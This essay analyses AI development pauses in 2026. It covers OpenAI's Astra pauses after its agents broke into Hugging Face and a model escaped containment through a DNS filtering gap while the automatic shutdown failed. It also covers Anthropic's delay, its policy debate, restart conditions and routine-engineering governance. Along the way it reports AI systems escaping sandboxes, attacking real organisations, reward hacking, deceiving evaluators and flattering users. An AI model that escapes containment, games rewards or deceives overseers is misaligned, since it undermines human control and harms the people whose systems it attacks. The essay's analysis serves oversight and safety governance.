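OpenAI used nearly all of these responses on Astra within about six weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI announced it on August 18 without giving its dates. At a security conference early that month, staff had hinted at a slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

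On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. The next day it paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the weights. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

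By August 18, some of Astra's training and testing had met the new requirements, but many workloads were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to collect evidence about whether the large run would be safe.

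On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On September 1, it designated Astra Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The limited rollout began on September 3, 27 days after the partial pause.

The partial pause of August 7 fits the Preparedness Framework's rule that Critical models need safeguards during development, since it stopped only the work that lacked them. Axios also describes the slowdown as required by the framework. The two-week training pause is harder to attribute to the framework because OpenAI linked it to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part.

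The framework left the safeguards for that level largely open, so OpenAI wrote the detailed requirements in August. Later that month, it judged for itself that it had met them well enough to restart the large run. Its September 1 announcement doesn't name anyone who approved the restart. OpenAI also left most of the evidence on safeguards and alignment for the system card, due at launch, so outsiders had no time to examine it before the first customers got access.

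Critics can make a good case that OpenAI acted late. It published its first framework in December 2023 and released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. That left six months to specify the next level of safeguards before a model might need them. This timing is the strongest support for Not For Private Gain's objection that the framework should already have contained those safeguards. A rule that requires safeguards during development can't work if the company starts designing them after a test shows that the dangerous ability may already exist.

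The critics can also point out that OpenAI widened its monitoring only after its agents had broken into another company. Had it taken its own forecasts of cyber ability seriously, it could have widened it in the spring.

A further complaint that OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until September 1 is weaker, because the company had already begun to apply the stricter controls on August 7. OpenAI had prepared too little for the result, but it reacted quickly in August and accepted what it calls great cost and delays to its research.

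### The second training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The August controls failed when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates this to September 20, which was 23 days after OpenAI had restarted the large run.

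Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If the alert was severe enough to fall under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the run lasted about two hours too long. The "minutes" entry in the table above therefore depends on a working shutdown switch, which a developer can confirm only by testing it on real runs.

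OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, and used the time to let teams of its own agents attack the research environment. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They escaped their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet.

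One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying bug in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The pause therefore also helped people outside OpenAI, who would otherwise have kept using the vulnerable version.

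OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, cut frontier training off from the internet, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on October 1. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23. The company had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes that monitors would detect but nobody would close in time, as had happened in September.

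OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, the company cited it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of September 28, said that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra until GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November. A company that releases models this often loses fairly little by skipping one, which makes the decision easier to take and to repeat.

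### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would postpone pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

The delay applies to one large training run. Anthropic is continuing smaller internal research and still sells its existing models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also reports that Anthropic has separately postponed the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse.

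WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, the delay halves the lead. The loss in ability is small, about 1.6 points at the recent pace on Epoch AI's index. Investors didn't seem worried, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although one day's trading is poor evidence of how much the delay will hurt the company in the long term.

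Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Safety and security work can begin once the company has cleared the model for internal use. The wait is a sensible halt to the riskiest internal work, and it gives testers two weeks before the model can influence its successor. But Mathur reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's period is less than a quarter of that minimum, though he has said the company may lengthen it.

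### Pauses required by rule and pauses by choice

Some of these halts followed from a published rule, while others depended on what executives wanted to do at the time.

| Step in 2026 | What stopped | Basis | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Preparedness Framework | Each workload meets the standard |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Apparently the company's choice | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
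| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Apparently the company's choice | Repairs after attacks by its own agents |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | "Safety standards", not further specified | Enough time to meet them |
| Anthropic, from November 30 | Pre-training of the next frontier model | The company's choice | Satisfaction with safety progress by January |

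A voluntary pause can address dangers that the rules' writers did not foresee. No capability threshold would have required OpenAI to stop training because of a gap in its DNS filtering. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so a rule triggered only by incidents would not have produced it.

A voluntary pause is weak because the executives who start it can end it when it becomes expensive. Employees who object can't point to a broken commitment, and a rival can't count on the pause when making its plans. A rule solves some of these problems, but it gives a company a reason to avoid finding that the rule applies. That difficulty contributed to Anthropic's decision to give up its earlier promise.

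### Anthropic's argument against promising to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. The rewritten policy dropped it. The argument in the current version from Anthropic has three premises and a conclusion:

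1. The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer paused to build safeguards, others with weaker safeguards would go ahead.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public, and the least careful companies would set the pace.
4. A pause by one company could therefore make the world less safe, so no company should promise one regardless of what the others do.

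Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The premise about total risk is true, but it doesn't show that a pause by one developer does no good. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is 9.6%. If one of them pauses and the others don't change, it falls to 7.8%. To cancel out that reduction, the pause would have to raise the risk from each of the other four to about 2.5%. Anyone making this argument therefore needs evidence that a pause makes the other developers more dangerous, beyond the fact that they exist.

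How much one company's pause reduces total harm also depends on the kind of harm. Withdrawing a single model does little against misuse, because an attacker may switch to an equally capable one. But every additional model adds to the danger that a model will act against its developer's wishes, so withdrawing one reduces that danger. For example, if OpenAI had stopped its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, no other company's agents would have broken in that weekend.

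Whether rivals would continue depends on how long the pause lasts and how they interpret it. In 2026, OpenAI halted training twice and Anthropic delayed a run, each without first getting a promise from the other. These cases show that a short pause is possible under competition, but not that one company will stop because another has. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, supports Anthropic's premise by citing the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards.

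GovAI objects that a pause could also change what others do. Pausing would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, because the company would have given up money to do it, and it might have moved governments to act. Anthropic would not get the same reaction by calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report while carrying on.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project forecasting group, argues that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Under this proposal, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

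Lifland's proposal rests on his view that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months at most. On that view, a pause by one company, or even one country, can only be a way to start negotiations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely if they make the right choices. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that companies couldn't build it safely.

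The two disagree about how hard the safety problem is, and nobody has good evidence to settle it. If the problem needs only another year of careful work, a short slowdown within the existing lead may be enough. If it needs ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and Amodei's objection to handing the lead to others becomes a reason to negotiate early.

The premise about influence is the weakest of the three. Amodei says Anthropic pulls other companies towards safer practices by attracting employees and customers who care about them, and he encourages new recruits to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic. In a footnote he accepts that this also works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. thezvi uses this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to argue that if a company can set an example from second or joint first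 place, racing to stay ahead gains it only some extra influence and pushes everybody else to go faster too.

A company can also lose influence by refusing to pause. GovAI reports that some people trusted Anthropic's commitments less after it dropped its promise to pause, and worries that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. However, a company that stopped for several years would lose the revenue and frontier models that its safety research depends on. A pause that long could plausibly reduce its influence, but a six-week pause is unlikely to.

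Even if all three premises hold, they are reasons only against a promise to pause regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic's old promise already had an exception, so Anthropic did not need to drop it to avoid an unconditional commitment. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

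GovAI gives a better reason for the change, which is that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing so means an expensive pause. If it plans to use the exception instead, it has an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. GovAI disliked the new policy at first, but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do than to make a promise it was unlikely to keep.

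Later events fit this explanation. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, under a policy that did not require a pause at that point. Nobody can know whether it would have announced this as readily if it had then been required to pause. A company can keep a required pause and reduce the incentive to avoid triggering it by letting someone else decide whether a model has reached the threshold. GovAI also suggests smaller unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level.

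### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy replaces the old promise with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
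- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their safeguards. It will delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

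Anthropic has promised to delay in the two cases where delay is easiest, when it has a comfortable lead and when everyone in the field is careful. In the most likely case, several companies are close together, at least one is careless, and nobody can be sure what the others have. Anthropic has not promised to delay then, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its commitments don't cover.

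In late 2026 Anthropic seems to be in that middle position. Its Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rank in the top two on Epoch's index, so Anthropic would struggle to show clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. The promise for a company in the lead probably doesn't apply, so the delay announced in November is best understood as voluntary.

The condition that every competitor must be careful is also very hard to meet. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, but these companies keep such evidence secret for the same commercial reasons that Anthropic gives for its own redactions. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which case applies.

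These commitments would be much more useful if developers published enough for others to check them, because a competitor can respond to a commitment only if it can tell when the commitment takes effect. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming to one company that another has certain safeguards, without revealing how the other company's models work.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

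On November 30, OpenAI proposed a common rule to address the same problem. Eight days earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on measures of AI progress and on the monitoring improvements a company must make before crossing each threshold. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a proposal for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards and human abilities improve.

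The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n). For example, a model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

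Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure. A developer can calculate it during pre-training, long before anyone has built tools around the model or tried to draw out its dangerous abilities. It also improves gradually, so it doesn't suddenly reach a ceiling like a test with a fixed set of questions. A government or an outside evaluator could keep the test text secret and run the calculation itself.

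But perplexity misses much of the growth that makes a new assessment necessary. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and new tools don't change its perplexity at all. Perplexity also depends on the choice of text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to standardise both. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside it, and companies would probably have to rely mainly on those for a finished model.

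A shared threshold addresses the concern that rivals would continue if one developer paused, provided the rivals accept it and someone can check that they comply. OpenAI has asked other leading developers to join its commitment. Amodei doubts that such commitments are enough, because a single company that breaks them could still endanger the public. He wants a law that lets regulators block the training or deployment of a model that crosses a threshold without matching improvements in safety. The two companies largely agree on what the rule should do and differ mainly on whether it needs legal force.

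Amodei has the better argument on that point, because a voluntary limit is easiest to keep for companies far below it and hardest for the one about to cross it, which is the company it needs to restrain. OpenAI's standards could still be useful before any law exists, since legislators would need measures that developers already know how to apply.

### What a restart condition has to state

A pause needs conditions for ending it. Most of those announced in 2026 were too vague for an outsider to check, and they left OpenAI and Anthropic free to restart at any time or not at all. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold in August until it had "more evidence of alignment". It will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company didn't describe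 those improvements. Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

A checkable condition for ending a pause states which models and kinds of work the pause covers, and any exceptions. It specifies the evidence that would end the pause, including the test, the version of the system tested, the required result and the number of attempts. It also states who runs the test and who approves the restart, preferably different people, and the date by which the company will publish the result or explain why the pause continues.

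A developer can easily run too few attempts. If an agent attacks a research environment 300 times and never escapes, the test can't confidently rule out an escape rate slightly below 1% per attempt, because even at 1%, 300 attempts would produce no escapes about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). With 1,200 agents at work, roughly the number that used the message board before the Hugging Face attack, a 1% rate would mean about 12 escapes. To be similarly confident that the expected number was below 0.1, the developer would need about 36,000 attempts without an escape.

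Even that calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the agents try as hard in the test as they would in a real run. The count also has to restart after a repair. OpenAI's agents escaped in September, and the company fixed the holes they had used. The earlier attempts are good evidence about the old environment, but only new attempts can show whether the repaired one contains the agents.

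The shutdown system failed when OpenAI needed it, so it needs its own condition for resuming work. A developer could require the system to stop live training runs within five minutes in each of 50 unannounced drills before work returns to full scale. The developer could publish such a standard without revealing any vulnerability or training method.

A company may find during a pause that it chose the wrong test for ending it. It should be able to change the test, as long as it publishes the old version, the new one and the reason before restarting the system. Otherwise it could switch to an easier test that the system already passes.

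## Can rapid change be handled as routine engineering?

Software companies routinely change their services without consulting their boards. One view of AI governance is that developers can treat even fast-improving models the same way, using the ordinary procedures that keep other complicated services running.

Companies that run IT services commonly sort changes into three classes, following a body of guidance called ITIL:

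- A standard change is low-risk and well understood, such as replacing a failed server. Someone has approved the procedure in advance, so staff can carry it out without asking again.
- A normal change needs its own assessment and approval, and a riskier one goes to a more senior approver.
- An emergency change can't wait for the usual assessment, perhaps because the service is down or attackers are exploiting a flaw. Staff approve it quickly and finish some of the paperwork afterwards.

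In ITIL, a change is standard, normal or emergency. A developer handles a change as routine if it treats the change as standard or normal. The emergency class is for urgent changes, which aren't always dangerous. Faster approval suits a rollback, but a change that may have brought a model to a new capability threshold needs slower approval, with more evidence and more independent reviewers. ITIL has no separate class for such a change, since even a very risky change counts as normal if there is time to assess it. A change of this kind is better called exceptional, because the developer's standing procedure can't show that it is acceptably safe.

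### Why practice helps

A company that updates its product every week practises releasing it about 50 times a year. Staff learn which alarms matter, and they discover that the rollback script is broken during a routine release rather than an emergency. A committee that meets only in a crisis may have new members each time and a procedure nobody has tried.

OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026 when the company needed it. In November, OpenAI disclosed that it had since built a "control room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works through the servers that run the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own shutdown. Engineers can test one shared switch every week much more easily than dozens of separate ones.

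Several other routine methods get better with use. In a staged rollout, a few users get the new version first. If an update causes a visible fault in one conversation in 10,000, and the first 1% of users have a million conversations with it, about 100 of those conversations will show the fault before anyone else gets the update. Regression tests check that a new version can still do what the old one did. After a failure, a blameless review reconstructs what happened without punishing the person who made the mistake, because people who fear for their jobs tend to leave things out.

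Frequent releases also put fewer changes in each update, which makes the cause of a problem easier to find. If an update with ten changes goes wrong, engineers may have to check all ten, plus 45 pairs of changes that might have interacted, instead of a single change.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for this approach in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people, organisations and laws adapt slowly. They argue that society has time to correct mistakes, and that familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted permissions can keep AI systems under control.

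Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for customers. A hospital may take years to change how it works, however good the latest model is, but a developer can use a new model in its own research within days. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore gives the developer little protection from its own agents. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not depend on wider adoption. They could fairly reply that better use of familiar controls would have prevented it, but the developer would then have to apply those controls as fast as it builds models.

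### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's account of November 18 describes such a procedure. A model passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and needs a safety review to advance. At each stage, the company evaluates the model together with its safeguards.

OpenAI's main safeguards change from one stage to the next. During research, it assumes it can't yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends heavily on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models offline, inside sandboxes and virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of them.

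During internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet and the company's chat system and code. This necessarily weakens containment, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

In ITIL's terms, each move to a new stage is a normal change with a demanding review. This order makes sense because evidence about a model's behaviour accumulates before the model gains access. But a review between stages can miss changes within a stage, since a research model can become much more capable during a single training run without leaving the first stage.

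### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to training. It argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

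*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), reports that several senior people would review each case, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for training would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

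Under this proposal, the head of safety would have more power over a training run than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has over a release, because the company's leadership can reject the group's advice. That would be an improvement, although all the reviewers named are insiders.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Requiring a safety case for every run would make review routine but wouldn't strengthen the evidence, and busy staff could copy most of the last case into the next one.

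### The premises of the argument

The argument for handling rapid change as routine engineering has five premises:

1. Change comes in steps that the developer can observe.
2. Tests and monitoring detect the faults that matter.
3. The developer can reverse the harm from a bad change.
4. The people who run the process are free to stop it.
5. Review keeps pace with change.

If all five are true, a developer can approve even large improvements through its standing procedures. If one is false for some kind of change, those procedures may still work well for other kinds.

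### Observing the steps

A developer knows when it starts a training run, adds a tool or releases a version, but it may not know what several such changes do together. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, studies this problem in nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, closed valves blocked the backup cooling water, a relief valve stuck open, and an indicator misled the operators about that valve. Each failure was fairly ordinary, but together they left the operators unable to understand what the reactor was doing.

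Perrow called this property interactive complexity. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought the design of some systems made them inevitable, even if rare. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, since they add parts that can interact.

Anthropic found a comparable problem in its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which its models practise tasks. Some of them allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese report on the company's August announcement, Anthropic stopped changing these environments for about a month in April 2026 while it reviewed them. More than 10% had faults, including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings.

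Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attack internal and outside systems, and alter its own reward. It had not behaved comparably before this training. The experiment deliberately concentrated faulty environments, so it exaggerates the effect of ordinary training. Still, an engineer who looked at one of these environments might have seen only a scoring error.

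AI developers have an advantage over nuclear plant operators because they can save a model during training and return to that version. Anthropic rolled Claude Mythos Preview back three days in February after it saw signs of reward hacking. Some researchers also dispute Perrow's pessimism by pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-drilled crews run complex systems with few accidents. But their equipment changes much more slowly than AI models do.

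The premise is true of the individual changes a developer makes but often false of their combined effect. Smaller steps would help, as long as staff also test the combined result.

### Finding the faults that matter

Regression tests check for faults that somebody has already thought of, and a small trial can miss a rare fault. Suppose a new version does serious harm in one conversation in 100,000. In a trial of 20,000 conversations, there is only an 18% chance that the harm occurs at least once. If it does, the average user rating will hardly change.

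Routine engineering can find rare faults through a staged rollout, which eventually reaches enough people to expose them. The developer turns each fault it finds into a new test. Over several years, this can produce a much better set of tests than any committee could have written at the start.

Routine engineering works best for faults that annoy users, because users complain about them. A user who gets help with an attack won't report it, and someone who enjoys being flattered may give the answer a high rating. When a model is near the threshold for a dangerous ability, failing a test may only mean that the testers didn't elicit the ability well. A developer can't wait for customers to supply the missing evidence about such abilities.

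### Reversing a version and reversing harm

Rolling back an AI system doesn't retrieve stolen passwords or cure someone who has been poisoned. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks most closely: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Because of the last criterion, the policy deals mainly with harms for which a rollback would come too late.

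Staged release can still greatly limit damage. If 1% of users have a faulty version for four days, they use it about as much as all users would in 58 minutes. This is a strong reason to expand access slowly when harm grows with use. Staged release gives much less protection when a single attacker among that 1% could do most of the damage.

A model's faults may also survive a rollback if the model wrote training data for a successor or graded the successor's answers. OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training would make it easy to trace all such uses, so that staff could remove the effects. Without that tracing, a developer might withdraw a misaligned model but leave its effects on the successor in place.

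### Freedom to stop

The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined a failure to stop a launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In January 1986, the rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather, and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for it. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they analysed the damage, found reasons to accept it, and became used to slightly more damage.

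Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Most of the people involved followed NASA's procedures, which included rigorous formal reviews before each flight, and she rejects the explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to meet a schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. They couldn't support their worry with the kind of numbers NASA expected, and their own managers overruled them.

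A serious objection to relying on practice is that a team that has handled 40 strange alerts without an accident gets faster at handling them but may also stop finding them strange. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff were free to stop the hacking evaluation but saw no need to.

The developer can reduce this danger by writing its stopping rule in advance and making the stop automatic, as OpenAI proposes for alerts that nobody acknowledges. It should also record each time staff relax a limit, so that someone outside the team can review the small exceptions together.

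Some evidence suggests that stopping can also become routine. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman put OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in the "normal course" category. Treating a cancelled release as unremarkable is healthy for a company because employees are then more likely to suggest one, but it would be much less healthy to treat the deception that led to the cancellation the same way.

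### Reviewing fast enough

Suppose one team needs ten days for a full review, and a new update arrives every week. After 20 weeks, the team has finished 14 reviews and has six updates waiting. The company can hire more reviewers, shorten the reviews, skip some, or release less often.

OpenAI chose partial automation when it revised its safety policy in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety testing. In The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, Johannes Heidecke, who worked on preparedness at OpenAI, says automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

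By November 2026, OpenAI had also accepted slower releases as a consequence of its new requirements. This is the most convincing defence of treating rapid change as routine engineering, because a developer can always delay a release until review is finished. The routine then limits how fast the system changes, and a company can't cite it as a reason to move faster than its reviewers.

Waiting is harder once an agent is running. Perrow called systems tightly coupled when one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. He thought complex systems need people on the spot who can use judgment, while tightly coupled ones need central control and rehearsed responses, so a system that is both has conflicting needs. A 35-second shutdown helps with the speed, but a person or monitor still has to assess the situation well enough to trigger it. Developers can also loosen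 the coupling by building in delays, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a good test of routine handling because the company followed its usual process and later explained it in detail. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

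OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch a year earlier. This update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

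The new version then generally did well in automated evaluations. The small number of people who tried it in an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to two versions, also seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

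Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted its favourable numbers over their impressions. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The argument before the Challenger launch was clearly similar, though the stakes here were far lower. In both cases, people with relevant experience had a worry they couldn't quantify, and the process gave more weight to measurements.

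The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.

Ordinary engineering worked well at this point. OpenAI had a usable older version, a quick way to reduce the problem while it prepared the rollback, and enough user feedback to recognise the fault within days. It published a detailed explanation on May 2. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who had criticised the company's first account as thin, compared this one to a good review of a service outage.

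A slower rollout might have reduced the harm, but it is less certain that it would have exposed the fault, because the first small group of users liked the model. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy, or more willingness to act on its testers' doubts, before the problem became obvious among a larger number of users.

Monday's rollback also would not have helped anyone who had already quarrelled with a relative or stopped treatment on the model's encouragement. OpenAI doesn't report that the update caused such cases, but it raises mental health and risky behaviour as concerns. It also admits that it paid too little attention to how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

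OpenAI responded by changing its routine launch process. It added sycophancy tests and promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected a fairly subtle change, and it promised to explain even small updates in future. "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch," it wrote. Taken literally, that would leave almost no changes in the standard class, but it is a useful warning against classifying a change by how small it looks to the people who made it.

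### Anthropic's breaches and the misconfiguration dispute

Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and the company changed its explanation within six weeks. The cause is disputed, and it matters here because a wrong setting can be fixed routinely, whereas a model that attacks real systems when it has reason to know it shouldn't may be dangerous elsewhere.

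The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the tests. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers.

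Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for programs written in the Python language. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
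- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into another company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had good reasons, since the models had received false information, had not broken out of their test environment, and had pursued only the exercise they were given. Better network checks or live monitoring might have prevented the attacks. The company followed a blameless approach and promised to make repairs as if the responsibility were entirely its own and not Irregular's.

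Ross McKerchar, an outside security specialist, took a similar view at the time. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, he drew the same lesson from this case as from the Hugging Face attack, which he had described as more about containment than about the attacker. He argued that long-established security fundamentals still decided the outcome.

By August 31, Anthropic had expanded its explanation, attributing the incidents to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

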